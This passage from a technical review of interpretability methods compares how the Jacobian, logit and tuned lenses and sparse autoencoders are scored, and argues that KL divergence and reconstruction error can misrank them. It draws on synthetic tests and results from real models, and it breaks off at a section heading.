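1. Run the model on a prompt of 128 tokens and store its activations.
2. Choose one coordinate of the final vector, add up its values over all positions, and use backpropagation to find how this total responds to a small change in each earlier activation.
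3. Average the responses over starting positions. This gives one row of $J_\ell$ for every layer at once.
4. Repeat for every coordinate, then average the resulting matrices over a thousand prompts.

Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer of Sonnet 4.5 because including the last one sometimes added noisy words. The public code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where activations are atypical (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*). Each prompt requires one backward pass per coordinate of the activation, but researchers do this only once per model. Ten prompts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two at recovering intermediate concepts.

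Averaging over many prompts keeps a concept's general effect and dilutes effects specific to a single context. In the planet prompt, strengthening Mars makes "red" more likely because the prompt asks for a color. Across ordinary text, strengthening Mars mostly makes the model more likely to write "Mars" at some point.

An outside reviewer of the work explains the contrast with the tuned lens similarly. A map trained to predict the final layer links an activation to everything that usually follows from it, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the response to a change too small to set off most of those later computations, so it should stay closer to what the activation already contains.

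### Recovering known intermediate concepts

Each test prompt has a known intermediate concept that is a single token. The researchers decided in advance at which position to apply the lens. The table gives an example of each kind of prompt. The examples for the multilingual, association, poetry and typo sets come from a similar collection by the developers of a later lens, the R-lens.

| Set | Example | Intermediate concept |
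|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The color of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Multilingual | The opposite of "grande", asked in Spanish | small |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21, then 42 |
| Association | Strangers whisper about a shopper and hold up their phones | fame |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |
| Typo | A sentence with the word "resturant" | restaurant |

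A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if the concept is among its top $k$ words at any layer. The fraction of concepts recovered is called pass@k. To combine many values of $k$, Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against $\log k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. With $K$ for the largest $k$,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{\log K}\int_{1}^{K} \mathrm{pass@}k \;\, d(\log k)$$

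A concept whose best rank is $r$ contributes $1 - \log r/\log K$ to this average. If $K$ were 100, a concept would contribute 1 at rank 1, 0.5 at rank 10 and 0 at rank 100. Improving a concept's best rank from 10 to 1 would add as much as improving it from 100 to 10.

The Jacobian lens outperformed the logit lens modestly on the multihop and association sets and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the model's next token at the chosen position is a period or a line break, so a lens that predicts it well outputs punctuation. A lens with a KL divergence of zero would do the same at every layer.

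### The Mars prompt, layer by layer

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. On the planet prompt, the Jacobian lens's top word is "color" in the early middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but below layer 58 its top words are fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" further down its list at some layers. In the last few layers, all three lenses agree on the model's prediction.

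KL divergence favors the tuned lens here because it weights each token by the probability the model gives it. Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.8. A lens that gives "red" 0.6 can have a divergence as low as 0.09 nats. A lens that gives "red" 0.02 has a divergence of at least 2.6 nats, however it distributes the remaining probability. If this second lens puts most of its probability on "Mars", a correct intermediate concept, it scores about the same as if it had put that probability on "vah", which is nonsense, provided the model gives both words about the same low probability as the next token.

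The other example prompts show the same pattern. When the model silently evaluates $3^2 - 2$, the Jacobian and logit lenses both show "nine" and then "seven". Only the Jacobian lens also shows "arithmetic" in the layers below. When the model reads the letter sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens predicts the next letter, the logit lens gives mostly noise, and the Jacobian lens shows a coherent series of intermediate concepts.

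*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, repeats the comparison between the Jacobian and logit lenses on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. The prompt is an unfinished sentence about what the animal that spins webs has. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts replace it. The test uses only one prompt, but the person who ran it had no part in the original work and used a different company's model.

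### An advantage that doesn't depend on the input

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gives meaningful words, yet the tuned lens still has a lower KL divergence than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions these two lenses assign to the same vocabulary tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. Removing the tuned lens's learned bias $b_\ell$ reduced the divergence between the two lenses' outputs to nearly zero. The matrix $A_\ell$ was therefore close to the identity, and almost all of the tuned lens's advantage came from the bias, which is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about the activation.

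A constant can still improve the score a great deal. If a lens outputs the same distribution $q$ for every input, its average divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the model's average prediction over all inputs. Setting $q = \bar p$ removes the second part without using any information about the current text. A learned bias vector can do much the same by raising the probabilities of commas and common words.

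Suppose half the prompts lead the model to answer "red" with certainty and the other half "orange". A lens that always gives each word 50% has a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, but its output is the same whichever prompt the model has read. Another lens always gives 98% to "vah", 1.5% to the correct color and 0.5% to the wrong one. Its divergence is $-\ln 0.015 \approx 4.2$ nats, although a reader can identify the answer every time by comparing the probabilities of the two colors. The constant lens corresponds to tool A, which always output zero for Mars and Jupiter.

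*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a real case where a near-constant output scored well. The test ranked lenses by how high they placed the model's top next token. In GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. After the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ to zero, the Jacobian lens did better at seven of the 11. But across 60 prompts, the trimmed lens produced only nine different top words, all filler such as commas and spaces. The average score alone doesn't reveal this problem, but it is easy to detect by checking how much a lens's output varies between prompts.

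### Predicting the output as a goal of its own

A defender of the tuned lens can reply that Belrose and colleagues designed it to follow how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer, and that KL divergence is a reasonable score for that purpose. They also used these trajectories to detect prompt injection attacks, often with near-perfect accuracy, and found that examples that took a model many training steps to learn tended to need more layers to classify.

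This reply is right about what the tuned lens is for. The misranking arises only when researchers treat the score as a general measure of how much a lens reveals. But even for tracking predictions, a low divergence at an early layer is ambiguous. "Red" at layer 38 could mean that the model has already computed its answer, or that the trained map is using cues that usually precede "red". The second reading fits the other displayed prompts, where the tuned lens outputs the most likely kind of next token from early on. For example, predicting that a protein sequence will continue with a certain letter doesn't require identifying the protein.

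### Who chose the prompts

The test prompts favor the Jacobian lens because its inventors wrote them and built each one around a step that a good lens should reveal. Clear counterexamples are enough to show that KL divergence can misrank lenses, so this bias matters little for that claim. It matters more for estimating how often misranking occurs on ordinary text, where nobody knows the intermediate concepts in advance.

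Outside replications offer partial reassurance. The reviewer and two students reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens computed from only 25 prompts. *The Jacobian lens*, a page on a teaching site, reports that the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six sets in a model with 0.8 billion parameters. That test reused the same kinds of prompts, so it shows that the result holds in another model but not that it holds for other kinds of prompts. Ablating and swapping lens directions, a different kind of test, also favored the Jacobian lens.

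The GPT-2 experiments point the other way, though less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Their headline result is that the Jacobian lens scores poorly on the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues also found. Its scores on tokens further ahead are stronger evidence, because the lens averages over later positions and so should do relatively well there. But in GPT-2 small, it trailed the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats at each of the next five positions. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the first position to 7.3 at the fifth.

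This is limited evidence about larger models, because GPT-2 is a favorable case for the logit lens, as Belrose and colleagues had already noted, and the experiments included no prompts with known intermediate concepts. Part of the deficit may come from how the averaged Jacobian weights different directions. Another engineer, working with GPT-2 medium, added a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$, which raised agreement with the next token at every layer. At layer 12, agreement reached 0.294 on a small sample, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens. Like rescaling tool B's output, this changed the score without collecting any new information about the model.

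### Single tokens and false words

All three lenses can output only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. The number twenty-two may take two tokens, so no single entry in a lens's output can name it. Barez and colleagues list this limit among the Jacobian lens's main weaknesses. This limit doesn't explain the reversed ranking, because it applies equally to all three lenses and the test used only single-token concepts. But it does mean a high pass@k overstates how much of a model's reasoning a lens can show.

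The reviewer's work on Qwen shows that what a lens can display depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The Jacobian lens showed these phrases on ambiguous text, such as a sentence that ends in an unexpected line break and might be verse. The reviewer suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent something similar. If so, the lens can't display it as a single token in those models.

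Another weakness of pass@k is that it counts only the concepts a lens finds. If "Mars" is one of ten words and the other nine are false or irrelevant, the lens gets full credit at $k = 10$, even if "Mars" appears in only one layer. A reader without the answer key has to guess which word matters. The reviewer expects false positives for this reason and recommends the Jacobian lens for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to search for backdoors, it often placed the same unrelated words near the top in many layers. KL divergence doesn't solve this problem, since it treats all words that the model won't output next alike.

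### Early layers and the R-lens

Barez and colleagues estimate that the Jacobian lens is informative from about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In earlier layers, the words it produces are mostly noise. Either early activations contain little that a word can name, or they contain more and the lens fails to decode it. The R-lens helps distinguish these explanations because it reads the same activations with a different matrix.

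The R-lens follows the same procedure as the Jacobian lens but changes the backward pass, leaving the model's own computation the same. Ordinary derivatives pass through every nonlinear operation between the chosen layer and the end, and errors in the linear approximation can build up. The R-lens borrows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back to its causes. It treats the scaling factor in each normalization step and the nonlinear part of the activation function as constants, and it splits the signal evenly where the model multiplies two branches together.

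Its developers measured pass@10 separately at each layer and then averaged over layers and five kinds of prompts, which is stricter than counting a success at any layer. They tested dense models, which use all their parameters for each token, and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLPs. The R-lens scored higher than the Jacobian lens on every model except the smallest of each type, both over the first half of the layers and over all of them. The gain grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time.

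Individual prompts show where the gain comes from:

- On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4. The Jacobian lens never surfaced it at that position.
- On "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the Jacobian lens.
- On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens placed it outside the top 1,000.

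These cases suggest that some of the early noise comes from the lens itself. As a check, the developers trained simple classifiers on the activations to distinguish ten concepts. The classifiers usually reached 99% accuracy closer to the layer where the R-lens first showed the concept than to the layer where the Jacobian lens did. However, most concepts found early also appear in later layers, so the R-lens is more useful for finding the layer where a concept first appears than for finding out whether the model represents it at all.

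Another refinement, the J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, combines these backward rules with training on intermediate concepts. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and chooses the weights that best recover the intermediate steps in a set of labeled questions. The J++-lens is thus trained partly on recovery, as the tuned lens is trained on KL divergence. A high score on similar questions is therefore weaker evidence for the J++-lens than for the Jacobian lens, and a fair comparison needs questions of a different kind.

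### What the averaged Jacobian measures

Later mathematical work complicates the idea that the Jacobian lens succeeds by avoiding averages. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the rest of the network as a function $f$ from an activation to the average of the final vectors at the same and later positions. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

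$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_f(h)\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The right side is the slope of the least-squares linear fit to $f$. Under this assumption, the Jacobian lens is a linear approximation to a conditional mean, just as a lens trained on squared error would be. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no bias term, and the quantity it approximates covers later positions as well as the next token. The reviewer reads the original experiments as evidence that later positions matter, since versions of the Jacobian lens that used only the current position beat the logit lens by only a small margin.

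Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian assumption because real activations contain rare, extremely large values. Without it, the average derivative can differ from the least-squares slope. For example, if $f(h) = h^3$ and $h$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is $\mathbb{E}[3h^2] = 1$, but the least-squares slope is $\mathbb{E}[h^4]/\mathbb{E}[h^2] = 0.6$. For a Gaussian with the same variance, both are 1. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and measure it in Qwen3-8B. Both the gap and the error from treating a curved function as a straight line shrink toward the output, which may explain why early layers are the hardest to read.

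Yan and colleagues also built versions of the lens from different subsets of position pairs and scored each one in two ways. The next-token score counts how many layers in a row, going back from the end, have the true next token as the lens's top word. The concept score counts the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept is in the top ten. The averages over the six sets of prompts were:

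| Position pairs in the average | Next-token score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Different positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

The two scores sometimes agree. Keeping the strongest 20% of pairs improves both, and dropping the same-position pairs worsens both. But the same-position version predicts the next token better than the full lens and shows intermediate concepts less often, as does the version with only the strongest 1% of pairs. Agreement with the output is therefore some guide to how well a lens recovers intermediate concepts, but it is unreliable even among closely related lenses. These figures come from one model, and the differences in next-token score are small.

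Ostrow and colleagues describe which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

- $a(v)$ is the average size of the change in the final vectors when the activation moves slightly along $v$.
- $\rho_\tau(v)$, between 0 and 1, is the share of this effect that remains after averaging over later positions.
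- $\rho_c(v)$, also between 0 and 1, is the share that then remains after averaging over contexts.

If a small change pushes the final vector one way at the next position and the opposite way at the position after that, the two effects cancel, however large each is. A document's topic tends to have a steady effect, which survives, while a word's grammatical type changes from token to token, so its effect largely cancels out. A concept's absence from the Jacobian lens's list is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, especially if the concept's effect varies with context.

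None of the three factors depends on how much of the activation's variance lies along $v$. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favored by the lens can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of that variance. Gurnee and colleagues found that the 25 or so lens directions active at one time in Sonnet 4.5 explained at most 10% of the variance at any layer. A tool could lose all of that content, including "Mars", and still reconstruct 90% of the variance.

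## Sparse autoencoders scored by reconstruction error

The Jacobian lens responds to a direction regardless of how much of the activation's variance lies along it. Researchers train SAEs, by contrast, to reproduce as much variance as possible with a few latents, then usually score them by how much they reproduced. On synthetic data with known concepts, an SAE whose latents are all muddled can score higher than one whose latents are all correct.

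### The training loss and the plot of error against L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write the loss of current SAE designs as a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}_p$$

- The first term is the squared reconstruction error.
- $\mathcal{L}_s$ penalizes active latents. In the basic design it is $\|z\|_1$, the total strength of the latents. In JumpReLU SAEs, where each latent stays at zero until it passes a learned threshold, the penalty levels off as a latent gets stronger, so it comes closer to a count of active latents. TopK SAEs drop this term and keep only the $k$ strongest latents. BatchTopK SAEs keep $k$ per input on average across a batch, so one input can use more than another.
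- $\mathcal{L}_p$ revives dead latents, which have stopped being active on any input. In BatchTopK SAEs, a group of dead latents tries to reconstruct the leftover error $h-\hat{h}$, and the term is the squared error of that attempt.

None of the three terms refers to the concepts the model uses. Researchers assume that an SAE can be both sparse and accurate only if its latents match those concepts.

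Researchers usually compare designs by plotting MSE or FVE against L0. They train each design at several values of L0 and draw a curve through the results. Allowing more active latents lowers the error, so a fair comparison requires equal L0, and the design with the lowest error at a given L0 is considered the best. This comparison assumes that L0 has no correct value.

### A correct autoencoder with the higher error

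Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this practice on synthetic activations. They chose 50 perpendicular directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each activation was the sum of the features present in it. The most common feature was present in about 35% of activations and the rarest in 5%, and the features' occurrences were randomly correlated. Each activation contained 11 features on average, so the true L0 was 11.

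They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. At an L0 of 11, the latents matched the true features. At 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. At 5, every latent mixed several correlated features.

They also built an SAE by hand from the true feature directions and limited it to the same L0 of 5. On 100,000 synthetic activations, this correct SAE had an MSE of 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, although their latents bore little resemblance to the true features. The correct SAE had worse reconstruction at every L0 below 11, so anyone relying on the plot would have rejected a training method that recovered the true features.

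A smaller experiment ruled out that training had simply got stuck. With five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and lowered its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for four of the features each gained some of the fifth, in a positive amount when the fifth tended to occur with the other four and a negative amount when it tended not to. Negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

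### Why mixing lowers the error

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) analyzes the smallest case, an SAE with one latent for two features. Suppose one feature stands for "planet" and the other for "Mars", which occurs only with "planet". Let 30% of activations contain "planet" alone, 10% both, and the rest neither.

If the latent is active at strength 1 whenever "planet" is present, and its direction is exactly "planet", the squared error is 1 whenever Mars is present and 0 otherwise. The MSE is 0.1. But the direction with the lowest error is the conditional mean of the activation given that the latent is active. Mars is present in a quarter of those cases, so this mean is "planet" plus 0.25 of "Mars":

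$$0.3 \times 0.25^2 + 0.1 \times 0.75^2 = 0.075$$

Mixing has lowered the error by a quarter, but the reconstruction now contains a quarter of Mars whenever any planet comes up, although no activation contains a quarter of Mars. Mixing is a form of averaging because the latent's direction averages over all the activations on which it is active, just as tool A's constant zero averaged over Mars and Jupiter.

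When the two features were independent, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent learned its own feature correctly. The SAE's constant offset, however, contained the other feature at its average strength of 0.2, which was exactly how often that feature occurred.

They also calculated the loss for a latent that uses one direction both to detect and to reconstruct, with the same probabilities as in the planet example. The loss was again lowest at a mixture, and adding a sparsity penalty did not change which mixture was best. The best direction is about 0.96 of "planet" and 0.29 of "Mars", with an MSE of 0.070. A strong penalty prevented mixing when two features were only weakly correlated and either could occur alone, but not when they tended to exclude each other.

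A mixed latent may carry more information than a pure one, which could count in the trained SAE's favor. In this last version, the mixed latent's strength is 0.96 for a planet other than Mars and 1.25 for Mars, so someone who knew how it combined the features could tell them apart. The pure latent has strength 1 in both cases. But real features vary in strength, so 1.25 could also mean a strong "planet" without Mars. Readers also work from a description such as "planets", which leaves out the smaller features in the mix. The case for misranking therefore depends on people reading latents one at a time and by their labels.

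Nobody knows the true features of real models, so the evidence for mixing is indirect. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If the old latents had mixed in features that lacked their own latents, they should shift along the new latents' directions as the new latents learn those features. At every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, the old latents shifted more along these directions than along random ones, and the effect was much larger in narrow SAEs.

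Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of a low L0 by measuring how strongly latents that should be inactive still line up with arbitrary activations. In the synthetic data, this overlap was smallest at the true L0 of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200. Small groups of latents also detected known concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and mixing may be giving them a lower error than correct latents would.

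### Comparing designs on known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later built a larger test, *SynthSAEBench* (2026). It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations between features and hierarchies like that of "planet" and "Mars". They trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, because real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features.

Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct each activation from smaller subsets of their latents, came closest to the true features despite a poor fraction of variance explained (FVE). SAEBench shows the same pattern in language models. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick one latent at a time and subtract its contribution before picking the next, had a good FVE but recovered the true features poorly. When there are more features than dimensions, the feature directions overlap, and selecting latents this flexibly let the SAEs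 use the overlaps to reduce the error without learning the features.

Even with the correct L0, SAEs can have the same FVE but recover very different numbers of features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with 20 present at a time on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all reached an FVE of 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, which contribute most to the total variance.

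Synthetic tests are based on the assumption that activations are sums of separate directions. If real activations are not, there may be no correct set of latents to recover. But SAEs are based on the same assumption, so these tests should be relatively easy for them.

### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how much an SAE on a real model needs to learn in order to score well. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. The table gives results for JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160.

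| Version | Random part | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | None | 0.85 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each latent's direction stays within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of a random start | 0.79 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that determine which inputs activate each latent | 0.60 |
| Frozen decoder | Each latent's direction | 0.58 |

For the automated interpretability score, one language model described each of 200 latents from the texts that activated the latent most. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 text sequences would activate the latent. Half of the sequences did. With BatchTopK SAEs, average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With the encoder frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

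Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores do not show that an SAE has found the model's own features. They calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of aligning closely with any given feature. However, the baseline is only partly random, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 limits the learned component to 0.31, and in BatchTopK SAEs this lowered FVE to 0.69.

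The drop in FVE from 0.85 to 0.79 is also larger than it looks, because unexplained variance rises by 40%, from 0.15 to 0.21. The fully frozen decoder leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE, even though Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions to match the covariance of real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly, FVE was only 0.46. The baselines are therefore stronger evidence against the automated interpretability score, which barely separated the trained and soft-frozen SAEs, than against FVE.

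A medical imaging study randomized the model instead of the SAE. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on image models' internal vectors, or embeddings, for 909,873 CT and MRI slices. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, which is specialized for medicine, from an untrained copy of it with random weights, and from DINOv3, a general image model. The study reports $R^2$, which is the same as FVE, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for recognizing anatomy from the latents. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

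| Model | $R^2$ across 32 SAE settings | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | about 0.82 at best |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 |
| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | about 0.85 at best |

The SAEs on random-weight embeddings had an $R^2$ close to that of the SAEs on the trained model's embeddings but were far worse at identifying anatomy. DINOv3's SAEs had a lower $R^2$ than BiomedParse's but a higher best AUC. Wesp and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is a poor proxy for meaningful content.

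This failure differs from the one in the synthetic tests. The rows of the table describe different embeddings, and an SAE can accurately reconstruct the embeddings of a network that has learned nothing about anatomy. Its high $R^2$ is then accurate but uninformative about the images. The study therefore gives a reason not to compare $R^2$ between models, but it does not show that $R^2$ misranks two SAEs on the same embeddings.

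### When one direction holds most of the variance

FVE can also mislead within a single model. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often regardless of the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these activations can place up to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along one direction.

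Let $w$ be the share of the variance along this direction, and let $U$ stand for the unexplained fraction, $1-\mathrm{FVE}$. Then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and $U_{\text{rest}} \approx U_{\text{total}}/(1-w)$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs had an FVE of 0.9996 but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, about 890 times the reported error. An SAE that reproduced only the dominant direction would still have an FVE of about 0.999.

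Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output afterward. At the same L0, this reduced the error in the remaining variance by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. Leaving out the first token of each text is simpler but works only in some models. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The distortion is milder in some published SAEs, such as Gemma Scope 2, where the unexplained fraction of the variance outside the dominant direction is about twice the overall figure.

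### Equal error but different readouts

Even without a dominant direction, MSE adds up errors without recording which facts they affect. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, makes this precise using linear readouts. A linear readout is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, with weights fitted to predict some quantity, such as whether Mars is present. Ridge regression fits the weights by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. If the rows of a matrix $X$ are $n$ activations, the fitted predictions for any list of target values $y$ are $K_X y$, where

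$$K_X = X\left(X^\top X + n\lambda I\right)^{-1}X^\top$$

The distortion for that target is $\|K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y\|^2$, the squared difference between a readout's predictions from the original activations and its predictions after being refitted to the reconstructions. By Proposition 1, two reconstructions can have the same MSE, the same L0 and the same average distortion over all targets, even though each preserves a readout that the other distorts.

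The proof is a two-dimensional example. Let one activation contain only Mars and another only Jupiter, each at strength 1, and let $\lambda = 0.5$:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat{X}_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat{X}_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Each reconstruction uses one latent per activation and has a total squared error of 0.25. For a planet at strength $t$, the formula for $K_X$ gives a prediction of $t^2/(t^2+2\lambda)$, which is 0.5 at strength 1 and about 0.69 at strength 1.5. The first reconstruction changes only the Mars readout, from 0.5 to about 0.69, and the second makes the same change to only the Jupiter readout. The same construction works for any penalty because the prediction rises with $t$ for every positive $\lambda$.

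Both planets remain easy to detect in this example. Setting a strength to 0 instead of 1.5 gives a starker case. Both reconstructions then have an error of 1 and equal sparsity, but one has lost Mars entirely and the other has lost Jupiter. As with tools C and D, neither is better for every question, and a reader who cares about Mars cannot use the tied MSE to choose between them.

Deshpande's training objective adds the distortion to the usual loss:

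$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\|X-\hat{X}\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\|(K_X-K_{\hat{X}})Y\|_F^2}{\|K_X Y\|_F^2} + \mathcal{L}_s$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries, and the columns of $Y$ are random targets. Researchers who know which readouts matter can give the corresponding targets more weight. In a synthetic test, this lowered the median distortion for a chosen family of targets by 25% compared with training on MSE, with no observed increase in reconstruction error. The MSE term is still necessary because distortion is zero for any rotation of the activations, and the model's later layers can't adapt to a rotation the way a refitted readout can.

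Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with the SAEs in each pair differing only in the added term. The new objective reduced distortion on held-out text by 10.6–11.4%. Reconstruction error fell only very slightly, so each pair would have nearly tied on MSE. The new SAE was clearly better on 67–69% of random targets, and the old one on 9–10%.

Random targets are not concepts, and the new SAEs did not do better on every other test. On prompts that require working out which of two people a sentence refers to, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new reconstructions than with the old ones. In a pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, small groups of latents from the new SAE were no better at detecting labeled concepts than groups from the old one. The experiments confirm that MSE does not fully determine which readouts a reconstruction preserves,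 but they do not show that the new SAEs are more informative to a human reader.

### Several explanations of one activation

Two sets of latents can also produce exactly the same reconstruction. Suppose an SAE's dictionary contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, $d_1$ for "planets" and $d_2$ for "red things", along with two combinations of them:

$$d_3 = \frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d_4 = \frac{d_1-d_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

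An interpreter might label these "red planets" and "planets that are not red". The activation $3d_1 + d_2$ then has a second description:

$$3d_1 + d_2 = 2\sqrt{2}\,d_3 + \sqrt{2}\,d_4$$

Both descriptions have an error of 0 and an L0 of 2, but one reads as a planet with some redness and the other as a planet that is both red and not red.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that there is a dictionary for which any continuous encoder that achieves a given accuracy and sparsity has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs that learn the same dictionary may therefore still differ in which latents are active.

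The theorem says that such dictionaries exist, not that every SAE has one. Nelson and colleagues also give conditions that nearly restore uniqueness. The main one is that combinations of latents roughly preserve length. For some $\delta$ below 1,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|W_D z\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

If two sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ gave the same reconstruction, $W_D(z-z')$ would be zero, so by the inequality the codes must be equal. The planet dictionary doesn't satisfy the inequality because it puts four directions in a plane. Requiring the inequality for every possible combination of latents is impractical, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for latents in pairs of codes that actually occur. Their modified SAEs had lower error and more stable latents than standard TopK SAEs.

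Delisle and Tan found that trained SAEs can be severely non-unique. One latent can reproduce the dominant direction $v$, but so can two latents along $v+u$ and $v-u$, since the $u$ parts cancel. There are infinitely many such arrangements, and each training run produced a different one. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no close match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

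Adding a penalty on total latent strength raised the share of these top 50 latents that matched across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%. The penalty works because a latent that points partly away from $v$ needs more strength to reproduce $v$. In the planet example, the same penalty would favor "planets" and "red things", whose total strength is 4, over the other pair, whose total is about 4.24. The penalty can therefore separate descriptions that have the same MSE and L0, although a smaller total does not prove that the model uses that description.

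### Where reconstruction error remains useful

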